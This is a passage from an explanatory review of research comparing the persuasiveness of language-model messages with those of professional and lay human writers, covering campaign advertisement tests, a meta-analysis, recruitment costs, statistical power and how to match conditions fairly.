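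The two results may be compatible. Someone who knows that most messages do very little will predict the size of effects more accurately, even if they can't tell which message is best. That knowledge is useful for planning a campaign but not for writing a better message. The mask study also had only seven messages, and its practitioners were specialists in changing behaviour, not political consultants.

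### How much do professional advertisements vary?

Campaigns' own tests show that some professional advertisements are much more persuasive than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, covering 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and about half a million respondents. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had paid the company Swayable to test their video advertisements in online surveys. The data include every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran, so campaigns couldn't leave out unfavourable results.

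Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public-service video, such as one about texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers converted these answers to a 0–100 scale.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state races | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
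| 2020, races below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows how much the advertisements differed in persuasiveness, after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance. Across these elections and a second outcome (how favourably people saw the candidate), the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average.

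The researchers also tried to find out what the better advertisements had in common. Research assistants rated the advertisements for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics or practitioners thought important. Out of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a significant result in the same direction every time. "Pushier" advertisements made people more favourable to the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but pushiness didn't reliably predict the effect on vote choice.

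This helps explain why practitioners predict so poorly. If what works changes from one election to the next, experience from the last campaign may be of little use in the next. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns should test their advertisements instead. In their simulations, a Senate campaign would win the most votes by spending roughly 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives.

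The archive contains no advertisements by lay people, so it can't show whether professionals are better. It does show how unreliable a professional baseline can be when it consists of only a few messages. Suppose a model is exactly as persuasive as the average professional advertisement, and that professional advertisements vary as much as these did. The average of a random sample of n advertisements will then typically be wrong by 50% ÷ √n:

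- with one advertisement, by 50%
- with three, by about 29%
- with 18, by about 12%

A model with no real advantage could therefore seem to win or lose easily against a single advertisement, however many people watched it. (These figures come from candidate advertisements, and messages about policies may vary more or less.)

Testing could also make professionals much harder to beat. If advertisements vary in this way and follow a normal distribution, the best of five will on average be nearly 60% more persuasive than a typical one. A campaign would gain less than that because real tests have some error. Still, the possible gain is larger than the canvassers' relative lead of about 47% over random lay people, so testing may matter as much as whether the writer is a professional.

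### How models do against lay people

Models from the GPT-3 era were about as persuasive as lay writers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 participants. Participants read short messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, messages by lay people, or, in the control group, a neutral message. The policies included a ban on smoking in public places, a ban on assault weapons, a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

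The models' messages changed attitudes about as much as the lay people's did. Summerfield and colleagues put the effect of GPT-3's messages at about 2–4% on average for the smoking ban and gun control. But participants associated the more persuasive model-written messages with facts, logic and a dispassionate voice, and the more persuasive human ones with originality.

GPT-3 roughly tied with lay people, and its results against professionals were mixed. Readers rated its selected vaccine messages above the CDC's, while its articles had 83% of the effect of real propaganda. If professionals were consistently much more persuasive than lay people, GPT-3 should have done clearly worse against both professional baselines than against the lay one. The tasks were too different for this to be a strong argument, but there is no obvious sign of a large professional advantage.

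Lay people also vary in how persuasively they write. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* found the differences its title describes. The study measured perceived persuasiveness, so these differences may not carry over to changes in attitude. But they suggest that a crowdworker baseline depends on who signs up, just as a professional baseline depends on which consultants agree to take part.

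### Paying lay people to persuade

Lay people may not try very hard to persuade someone if they earn nothing extra for succeeding. To make the comparison fairer, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for success. They recruited 1,242 people on Prolific and randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers.

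Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 could chat with a human persuader and 354 could chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

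Overall, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. This is a difference of 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The share of correct answers shows the effect compared with having no persuader:

| Persuader argued for | Quiz taker alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
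| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it, which is about 1.6 and 1.9 times the human effect.

That is close to the ratio of 1.9 between newer models and professional canvassers on political questions. The similar ratios don't show that canvassers are no better than motivated lay people, because the quiz asked factual questions, such as who painted *The Scream*, and a canvasser's experience might be of little use there. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders only 14, so fast writing was an advantage in the quiz, as it was in the live-chat experiments.

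The bonus makes this a better crowdworker baseline, but Liu and colleagues couldn't measure how much better because they had no group of persuaders without it. Earlier research on incentives gave them reason to expect some benefit. Even if the bonus increased motivation, it couldn't give crowdworkers the skill that comes from years of practice.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. On the question types used in both studies, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers. The human persuaders came from the first study, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

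The human persuaders were therefore the same people, but changing the model was enough to turn a clear lead into an uncertain one. The paper's original title included the claim that language models "are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders". The revised title, which is about when and why this happens, fits the results better.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, mainly because quiz takers became harder to mislead. Those who had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers were less likely to follow its later advice, but Liu and colleagues found no such effect with human persuaders. A quiz with three questions would have shown a larger lead, and one with twenty might have shown none. The length of an experiment can apparently affect the result as much as the choice of opponent.

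### What the pooled evidence shows

A meta-analysis can in principle show whether models do worse against professionals than against lay people, because it combines many comparisons. Hölbling and colleagues screened 112 papers and kept seven, which gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the model's average and the human average divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, with a small correction for sample size.

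The pooled result was g = 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.09. Any average difference between models and people in these studies is probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The average difference between models and people is near zero, but the difference varies a lot between settings. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance would produce, was 76%. The reported interval and sample sizes imply that the true differences have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a similar new study could easily find people ahead by 0.2 or the model ahead by 0.25.

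Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies by the model used, the subject and whether the persuader could hold a conversation. None of these made a significant difference on its own. A combined analysis of all three explained about 82% of the variation, but it estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. It also found that GPT-3 did better against people than GPT-4 did, which would be strange if it reflected the models' abilities.

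They didn't code whether the human persuaders were professionals. (Their "participant type" describes the people in the audience.) But their list of studies makes it possible to sort the estimates by hand:

| Human side | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people: policy messages, the quiz, and debates with GPT-4 | 5 | 2,916 |
| Professional work: CDC messages, propaganda, and political videos | 5 | 13,772 |
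| Unclear from the coding: health stories | 2 | 734 |

Nearly four fifths of the participants in the meta-analysis were in comparisons with professional work, so crowdworker comparisons make up less of it than one might expect. The video of a teacher is counted as professional work here, although it wasn't a campaign advertisement.

The sorting also shows that the combined analysis compares models that were tested against different kinds of human messages. Claude's results came mainly from comparisons with political videos that professionals had made or researchers had chosen for their strong record, while GPT-4's came from comparisons with lay debaters and the health stories. Part of the reason Claude did worse than GPT-4 in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis could be that it was compared with stronger human messages. This can't explain GPT-3's strange lead over GPT-4, because three of GPT-3's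 five estimates also came from comparisons with professional work.

Comparing the lay and professional estimates with each other would show little, because each group has five estimates from only three papers, and the results vary a lot. A rough calculation suggests that the analysis could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, ten times the pooled difference between models and people.

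How studies are selected and coded could also affect such a comparison. Hölbling and colleagues intended to use the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. But for the CDC messages they used perceived effectiveness, even though the original study had also measured attitude, on which GPT-3 had a clearer lead. They also left out the experiment with eight political consultants, which had been available as a preprint since 2023. Their search was too early to include the professional canvassers, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding the canvassers would probably make models look better against professionals, simply because the canvassers faced much newer models.

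### Why GPT-4 beat consultants while Claude 3 Opus only tied with lay people

Summerfield and colleagues point out a puzzle in the early research. In one study, GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than political consultants. In another, by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, messages by Claude 3 Opus were no more persuasive than those of lay people. Claude 3 Opus was the newer model, so one might expect it to be at least as good a writer as GPT-4. It's then tempting to reason as follows:

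1. GPT-4 is more persuasive than consultants.
2. Claude 3 Opus is at least as persuasive as GPT-4.
3. Lay people are about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus.
4. Therefore, lay people are more persuasive than consultants.

GPT-4 clearly beat the consultants only on right-leaning messages, where Democrats had written the consultants' versions. If the left-leaning messages are the fairer test, the apparent conflict between the professional and lay comparisons largely disappears, because GPT-4 was roughly level with consultants on them and Claude 3 Opus was roughly level with lay people.

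The assumption that the newer model writes better is also doubtful. A newer model may be better at mathematics or programming without being better at writing a short political message, and neither study had both models write for the same readers. Even if Claude 3 Opus was the better writer in general, the instructions could have mattered more than the model.

The third step treats the lack of a significant difference as a tie, although either Claude or the lay people could have had a modest lead.

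The biggest problem is that the steps assume persuasiveness stays the same wherever someone measures it. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of fewer than 200 words about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, on which many Americans have strong opinions. The arguments in the Anthropic study were about 250 words long and covered newer questions, such as rules for space exploration, on which fewer people had made up their minds. Participants in that study gave their opinions before and after reading, while those in the consultant study gave them only afterwards. The messages also differed, and a few weak ones could have lowered either human average.

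An invented example shows how both results could be true even if consultants were better than lay people in both settings. Suppose these are the true effects, in points:

| Who wrote the message | Study A, familiar issues | Study B, newer issues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 8 |
| Consultants | 4 | 9 |
| Lay people | 3 | 8 |

Study A compares the model only with consultants, and the model wins by 2 points. Study B compares the model only with lay people, and they tie. Consultants are 1 point better than lay people on both sets of issues, but combining the two results would make them look 2 points worse. This happens because Study A uses familiar issues, on which the model does better against both groups than it does on the issues in Study B.

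The problem doesn't arise within a single study. Write M, P and L for the effects of the model, professionals and lay people. The model's lead over lay people is M − L, and its lead over professionals is M − P. The choice of baseline changes the lead by:

(M − L) − (M − P) = P − L

The model's effect cancels out, leaving the difference between the two human groups. When the results come from separate studies, the model's effect differs between them and no longer cancels, so the calculation mixes the effect of the baseline with differences in model, issue and method. For this reason, Summerfield and colleagues caution against reading much into their own combined average.

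### How far the baseline moves the result

The live-chat experiments give the best estimate so far, because the researchers used the same positions, outcome and type of control group throughout. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and were nearly twice as persuasive. If they had been just as persuasive but compared with random lay people, they would have won by 8.1 points and been nearly three times as persuasive.

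The researchers prepared and paid the groups differently, so this 2.2-point shift can't be attributed to professional skill alone. Lay people who had done well in a persuasion tournament matched the canvassers, so selecting the best lay people changed the result about as much as hiring professionals did.

A shift of about two points would matter much more where models have only a small lead. On the left-leaning messages, for example, GPT-4 was ahead of the consultants by an average of only 0.8 points. If lay people had written messages 2 points less persuasive than the consultants', GPT-4 would have led them by 2.8 points, but if their messages had been equally persuasive, the lead would have stayed at 0.8. The experiment had no lay writers, so it didn't test which case is closer to the truth.

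A better study would give professionals and lay people the same issues, brief, word limit, preparation time and reward, then randomly assign readers to their messages. It could measure the gap between the two groups without a model, so the result wouldn't go out of date whenever a company released a new one. Including a model would still be worthwhile, to show whether the gap is large enough to change whether the model is more persuasive than the human writers.

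The study would need many writers as well as many readers. If messages in both groups vary as much as the campaign advertisements did, and each writer contributes one, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.5 × √(2 ÷ n) times the average effect, where n is the number of messages per group. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that is 2.8 times the standard error. Even with an unlimited number of readers, it would therefore need about 16 messages per group to detect a 50% advantage for professionals, and about 98 to detect a 20% advantage. The consultant experiment had 18 messages by eight people, spread over six positions.

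## Why is it hard to recruit professionals for these experiments?

A study would need about 98 messages from professionals to detect a 20% advantage over lay people, by the calculation above. The experiment with political consultants had 18 professional messages, and the one with Accenture's writers had 20. Professionals are expensive, have little time, often want to stay anonymous, and may need their employer's agreement. It is also hard to say who counts as a professional persuader.

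### Pay and time

The live-chat experiments give the clearest comparison of costs, because Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader.

| Human persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Conversations | Conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 | 1,108 | 8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 1,030 | 18 |
| Canvassers, political questions | 19 | £140 | 975 | 51 |
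| Canvassers, donations | 18 | £140 | 1,020 | 57 |

Canvassers cost nearly 12 times as much per hour as lay crowdworkers. If every political conversation took the typical 14 minutes, the lay people's conversations cost about £3,100 in hourly pay and the canvassers' about £32,000. These totals exclude bonuses and pay for time spent waiting for a partner.

Live persuaders also have to be available when participants are, whereas a consultant can write a static message at any time. The researchers ran the experiments in set four-hour windows each day, with human persuaders and models both available. Participants assigned to a person were less likely to find a partner, because a persuader had to be free, but the researchers found that this didn't affect the models' lead.

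Professionals who charge more may also get less preparation. Unlike the debaters, the canvassers had no paid preparation and no practice conversations. Giving the 19 canvassers the same eight hours of paid research as the debaters would have cost about £21,000, compared with about £13,000 for the 56 debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues don't say whether cost was the reason, but a team with a fixed budget has to choose between hiring more professionals and preparing the ones it has.

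### Anonymity, employers and politics

In an exploratory survey for the consultant experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that most consultants would write messages only if they could stay anonymous. The researchers don't explain why, but a consultant who works for Democrats, for example, might not want clients to find their name on an argument that US elections are rigged.

The baseline is harder to judge because the consultants are anonymous, so readers can't look up which campaigns they worked on or whether those campaigns succeeded. Someone who had left the field years earlier could also have qualified.

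The studies' methods sections contain little information about employers who refused to take part, but professionals who were employees usually came from a single employer that had agreed to help. All the canvassers worked for one fundraising firm, the ten advertising writers for Accenture, and the three email writers for one wine retailer. Getting permission from one company is much easier than getting it from ten, but everyone in the sample then shares that company's hiring and training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose recruitment that could bias a human baseline, such as drawing experts from a single research group.

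Employers also have reasons to say no. Taking part in an experiment takes staff away from paying clients, and the published result may be that a chatbot writes more persuasive messages than they do.

Political imbalance is another problem. Conservative consultants were hard to recruit, and even in Broockman and colleagues' much larger forecasting study, most of the practitioners were Democrats. If Democrats are worse at writing right-wing messages, recruiting 80 of them instead of eight would measure that weakness more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well Republican consultants write.

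### Who counts as a persuasion expert?

Researchers who need scientific experts can start by looking at degrees. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, 74.4% of the people in the human baseline had doctorates. The researchers also matched people to questions in their field. Readers can infer from a doctorate roughly what training someone had, though it doesn't prove that the person is good at predicting experiments.

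Persuasion has no equivalent qualification, so researchers use job titles and experience instead. Such a definition can include people with very different amounts of practice. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) used eight expert recruiters from the freelance platform Upwork to judge job candidates, selecting them by job title, success rate on the platform, location and an hourly rate of $25 to $50. Some made two or three hires a month and others as many as 20 to 25.

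The canvassers' 10,000 career conversations are a better credential, but they measure experience rather than success. Yale University reported that political professionals were no better than lay people at predicting which messages would work, so a job title is weak evidence of skill.

Researchers can instead measure skill directly. To find their "selected laypeople", Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade other participants. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. The tournament took 9,475 conversations, about half as many as the four main experiments combined. The people it selected had shown skill at the exact task, but they weren't professionals, and some probably advanced through luck.

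### Does a fee get a professional's best work?

A professional who agrees to take part may not try as hard as they would for a client. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that too little time or motivation can make a human baseline artificially low, which exaggerates what a model can do. It asks developers to report how they motivated participants and how long participants spent on a typical question.

The canvassers' pay rewarded attendance more than persuasion. The four most persuasive won prizes of £250 to £1,000, totalling £2,500. Averaged over all 19 canvassers, that is about £132 each, less than an hour's pay. The debaters competed for the same prizes but also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. These bonuses averaged about £159 per debater, more than five hours' pay. But about one canvasser in five would win a prize, so the competition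 may have motivated them more than these averages suggest.

The researchers found no sign that human persuaders became less effective as they had more conversations. This makes it less likely that the canvassers got tired or gave up, but it can't show whether they tried their hardest from the start.

Even less is known about the consultants' motivation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them to try their best, but don't report a fee or any reward for writing a persuasive message. The consultants were anonymous, so a weak message couldn't damage their reputations.

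It isn't clear which professionals agree to take part. Consultants in high demand have less spare time and less need for a study fee, so volunteers may be less successful than average. But they may also be unusually curious about AI or confident in their own writing. Researchers could make this clearer by reporting how many people they approached and how those who refused differed from those who agreed.

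*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design research experiments, used a more demanding expert baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Using the best attempt makes the baseline harder to beat. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers could commission two messages for each position, test them on one group of readers and use the more persuasive one with another group. They would have to select the model's messages in the same way, or the comparison would favour the professionals.

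### The cost of having few messages

When professionals are hard to recruit, researchers often end up with many readers and very few messages. Extra readers can't make up for this.

Suppose that the messages from each source differ in their true effects, with a standard deviation of 2 points. (In the campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so 2 points would fit messages with an average effect of 4.) A study compares three messages by professionals with three by a model:

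1. The variance of a single message's effect is 2², or 4.
2. The variance of an average of three messages is 4/3.
3. The variances of the two averages add up, so the standard error of the difference is √(4/3 + 4/3), or 1.63 points.
4. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±3.2 points.

This uncertainty comes entirely from which messages the two sides happened to write, so it would remain even if every adult in the country read them. With 30 messages per side, the standard error falls to √(4/30 + 4/30), or 0.52 points, for a margin of error of about ±1.0.

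Differences between readers add further uncertainty. The next table shows the total 95% margin of error, assuming that each person reads one message and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Messages per side | 500 readers per side | 5,000 readers per side | Unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±4.5 | ±3.3 | ±3.2 |
| 30 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |

A study with 30 messages and 500 readers per side is about as precise as one with three messages and 5,000 readers. The margins for three messages are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the researchers already knew the standard deviation. If they had to estimate it from three messages per side, the margin with unlimited readers would grow from ±3.2 to about ±4.5.

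This matters when researchers draw conclusions about professionals and models in general, but not when they only want to know which of these particular messages did better. To generalize, their statistical model should treat the messages as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set that the same sources could have written. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that otherwise the rate of false positives can rise towards 100% as the number of participants grows. Two sets of three messages will almost never be exactly equally persuasive, so with enough readers, researchers will detect the difference and attribute it to the sources.

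The consultant experiment seems to have had this weakness from the start. When Hackenburg and colleagues planned it, they simulated the study 1,000 times and calculated an 86% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Their simulations accounted for differences between participants but not between messages.

Adding that variation would change some of the results. If messages varied by 2 points, GPT-4's 3.39-point lead without role-play on messages supporting deportations would no longer be significant (95% interval about −0.9 to +7.7), but its 6.27-point lead on messages against vaccine mandates still would be.

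Communication researchers were arguing about this problem decades before language models. Morley proposed testing a single message in each study and combining the studies later in a meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) argues that it is more dependable and efficient to test several messages in each study instead and treat them as a random factor. A team that can recruit only one consultant could follow Morley's approach, but the meta-analysis would need similar experiments from many other teams, and so far there are too few comparisons with professionals.

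Researchers who test only models can more easily follow the 1988 advice, because generating another message costs almost nothing. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), a study of how a model's persuasiveness changes with its size, allows for variation between messages, models and political issues.

A team with only three professional messages can also reduce its margin of error somewhat by adding cheap model-written ones. With 30 messages by the model and three by professionals, the margin with unlimited readers falls from ±3.2 to ±2.4. But it can't fall below about ±2.3 without more messages from professionals, however many the model writes.

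### Several messages by one author

Asking each professional for more messages is cheaper than finding more professionals, but it helps less. A good writer's messages will tend to be better than average and a poor writer's worse, so they aren't independent. The number of independent messages that would give the same precision is:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number each author wrote, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between authors. If ρ is 0.5, thirty messages by ten authors are worth 30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 15, independent messages, while thirty by three authors are worth only about 5.

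The number of authors limits precision. In this example, the average for three authors has a margin of error of at least ±1.6 points, even if each writes a thousand messages. The wine retailer's trials have this problem because the same three people wrote all the staff emails.

A model's messages also share an author, but this doesn't cause the same problem. Researchers testing GPT-4 want to learn about GPT-4 itself, but they recruit eight consultants to represent a whole profession.

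By the same calculation, the small number of professionals is less of a problem in the live-chat experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, across the lay people and debaters, individual persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If canvassers vary about as much, having only 19 of them adds uncertainty of about ±0.3 points to the estimate of their average effect. This is small compared with the 5.9 points by which they trailed the models, so hiring another hundred canvassers from the same firm would have added little. Hiring a few from each of several firms would have been more useful.

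### Using messages that already exist

Archival messages avoid most of these obstacles. Their writers have already done the work under normal conditions, for a real campaign or client, so researchers don't have to find, pay or motivate them. Messages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also can't have been written with its help, which is increasingly hard to guarantee for newly commissioned messages.

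Archives can also contain many more advertisements than researchers could afford to commission. Hewitt and colleagues had 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, or about 12 per campaign. Advertisements from the same campaign are probably similar, but even if a fifth of the variance came from differences between campaigns, the archive would provide about as much information as 190 independent advertisements.

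Researchers who use archived messages can't ask for the opposite position or a different issue, and they may not know who wrote a message or how long it took. Archives can also have the same political imbalance as volunteers. For example, Hewitt and colleagues' advertisements came from Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns.

When a study uses archived messages, the researcher, rather than the professional, also chooses which ones to test. The researcher could unintentionally pick weak examples, or texts that were never meant to persuade, like several of the CDC posts in the vaccine study. Researchers can reduce this risk by defining in advance which messages qualify and then drawing a random sample.

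## What makes a professional message hard to match with a model's?

Even a random sample of archived professional messages can make an unequal comparison with a model's, because professionals and models usually write under different conditions. In a survey experiment, most of these differences favour the model, some favour the professional, and a few could favour either.

### Length and medium

A longer text has room for more arguments, which is an advantage when researchers pay people to read to the end. The chatbots had this advantage over campaign advertisements, and the later models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote even more, a median of 757 words per conversation. In the vaccine comparison, the CDC's messages were about a third longer than GPT-3's, so length can't explain GPT-3's lead. Outside an experiment, people may stop reading a longer text before the end.

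Models don't reliably write the number of words requested. In *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, GPT-4's messages were on average about 8% shorter than the 187 words it was told to write. Goldstein and colleagues controlled length by discarding GPT-3's propaganda articles with fewer than 686 or more than 1,936 characters. This kept the articles close to the range of the human-written ones, but a GPT-3 article could still be about twice as long as the original on the same topic.

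Typed text suits a language model, but it prevents canvassers from using their voice and face, and would prevent people who make campaign videos from using pictures and music. A comparison in video would favour the professionals, since a language model needs a film crew or other software to turn its script into an advertisement.

### Audience, purpose and date

Professionals often write for a particular group, such as undecided voters in one district. If an experiment shows their message to a cross-section of the country, their knowledge of that group is wasted. The model may also be given more information about the reader than the professional had. For example, one version of GPT-4 wrote as a member of the reader's own party, and the HPV chatbots were told each parent's main worry.

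It's unclear how much tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Noels and colleagues describe one study in which people judged political advertisements more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, and another in which GPT-4's targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than good generic ones.

A health agency has to inform everyone, including people who have already had the vaccine and want to know about side effects. A model instructed only to persuade can use every sentence on people who are still hesitating. Karinshak and colleagues found that words related to risk made up about three times as large a share of GPT-3's messages as of the CDC's. With ten messages on each side, this could partly be a difference in style, but it's what one would expect if only GPT-3 was always trying to persuade. The agency might do better in an experiment that measured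 what readers had learned about side effects.

Archival messages also become dated, which usually favours the model because its messages are new for the experiment. Participants may also have seen the professional's message before, or others like it. If it changed their minds then, that change is already in the control group, and the experiment will underestimate the message's effect. Karinshak and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had probably seen many vaccine messages, and suggest studying the start of a crisis.

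### Accuracy and approval

An agency must be able to defend every claim it publishes, but a model's claims face no such requirement unless someone imposes one. The live-chat experiments suggest this gives the model an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was 0.05.

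These are correlations, so they don't prove that a false claim works as well as a true one. But they suggest that a professional who leaves out every doubtful claim may lose some persuasive effect and get no credit for honesty. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Timm and colleagues instructed models to invent plausible statistics. In personalised debates, these models changed people's positions more than standard human arguments did, though it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the false statistics and how much from the personalisation.

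Researchers can hold the model's messages to the same standard of accuracy as the professionals' by checking them, as Karinshak and colleagues did. However, they found that GPT-3 wrote reasonably well about themes such as community safety and returning to normal, but made more mistakes when it used specific facts. Screening for accuracy may therefore have left mostly general appeals among the model's messages, while the CDC still had to publish figures.

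Lawyers, scientists or managers may also have to approve a professional text, and any of them can add a qualification or remove a strong phrase. This approval process is a disadvantage for archival messages but not for most commissioned ones. The eight political consultants, for example, wrote anonymously and had no client to satisfy. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, notes that AI systems don't have reputational concerns as people do. But an organisation that publishes a model's text has a reputation to protect, so its lawyers would probably want to edit that text too.

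Approval may also prevent an embarrassing mistake that would make people less likely to trust the organisation's next message. A survey with a single message can't measure this benefit.

### Teamwork and testing

A whole team may have written an archival message, whereas a consultant writing for an experiment usually works alone. Researchers also help the model by writing its instructions, and they can draw on earlier experiments to do so. In the donation study, for example, they based the instructions on a strategy that had been effective in research on political action.

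Testing messages before release helps whichever side does it. A campaign may test several advertisements and broadcast only the best, so an archival message may already have outperformed several others, while a commissioned message has usually had no such test. *Artificial Influence* points out that an AI system can produce many candidates and select the most persuasive, which it compares to choosing the best speech from a team of speechwriters.

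### How much can selection add?

Suppose a model writes ten messages from the same brief. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a judge chooses one. On average, the chosen message will beat the average message by:

gain = r × s × e

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and those effects. The last term, e, is how far the best message typically stands above the average, in standard deviations. For ten messages, e is about 1.54. Then:

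- a perfect judge gains 1 × 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 points
- a judge whose ratings correlate 0.3 with the true effects gains 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points
- a judge who chooses at random gains nothing

Even 0.9 points is more than GPT-4's average lead over the consultants on left-leaning messages, which was 0.8. The gain also depends on the number of drafts:

| Drafts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 |
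|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |

A poor judge of messages gains less from choosing among a hundred drafts than a perfect judge gains from choosing among three. Political practitioners were barely better than chance at predicting which messages work, so someone who picks a favourite from ten drafts may add little beyond removing obvious failures.

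A test audience would do better. If 100 people read each of the ten drafts and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each draft's average is 2.5 points. The correlation between these averages and the drafts' true effects is then 2 ÷ √(2² + 2.5²), or about 0.62, and the expected gain is 1.9 points. With 500 readers per draft, the gain rises to 2.7 points.

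The gain from choosing the best draft can also be larger if the drafts vary more. Choosing the best of GPT-3's three propaganda articles on each topic gained 6.3 points, which by the same formula implies a standard deviation of about 7 points among the articles. Some of that gain was probably chance.

Karinshak and colleagues selected among GPT-3's messages but not the CDC's, because they assumed the CDC's were of consistent, professional quality. This makes the comparison unequal even if all the CDC's messages were competent, because choosing the best messages from a set raises the average quality. The assumption may still be a good reason not to screen the CDC's messages for errors.

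Giving both sides the same number of drafts and the same judge is fairer, but it doesn't guarantee equal gains. If a model's drafts are all alike, choosing among them adds little. Professionals may also discard several drafts before submitting one, without the researchers knowing.

### The matching dilemma

Researchers could remove many of these differences by giving both sides the same length, format and deadline. That isolates the writing, but it makes professionals work differently from how they normally do, as happened with the political consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 was better than the consultants or only better at this kind of exercise.

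The alternative is to let each side work in its usual way, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared chatbots with campaign videos. This compares products that a campaign could buy, but it doesn't show why one is more persuasive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professional video raises support for a policy by 6 points and a chatbot raises it by 9. To find out why, researchers could add a third group by asking the model for a script as long as the professional's and having the same actor perform it:

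- If the model's video also raises support by 6 points, the two scripts are equally persuasive and the chatbot's 3-point lead comes from its format.
- If it raises support by 8 points, the model's script accounts for 2 points of the lead and the chatbot format for 1.

The live-chat experiments came close to this by testing models both with and without limits on length and speed. But the limits matched only the average message, not the whole conversation, which lasted an average of 6.4 turns with the slowed models and 4.7 with the coached debaters. The models therefore wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters 280. The models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than five for the debaters. A tie under these conditions doesn't show that the two sides would be equally persuasive with the same number of words or facts.

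Campaigns deciding what to buy need the unmatched comparison, but finding out whether models write better arguments requires the matched one.

### Has the model already read the professional's message?

Agencies, charities and campaigns publish much of their work online, so a model may have been trained on professional messages. This could be a concern if the training data included the exact messages in the comparison, or results showing which of them worked. Training on other professional messages isn't a problem, because professionals also learn from each other's work.

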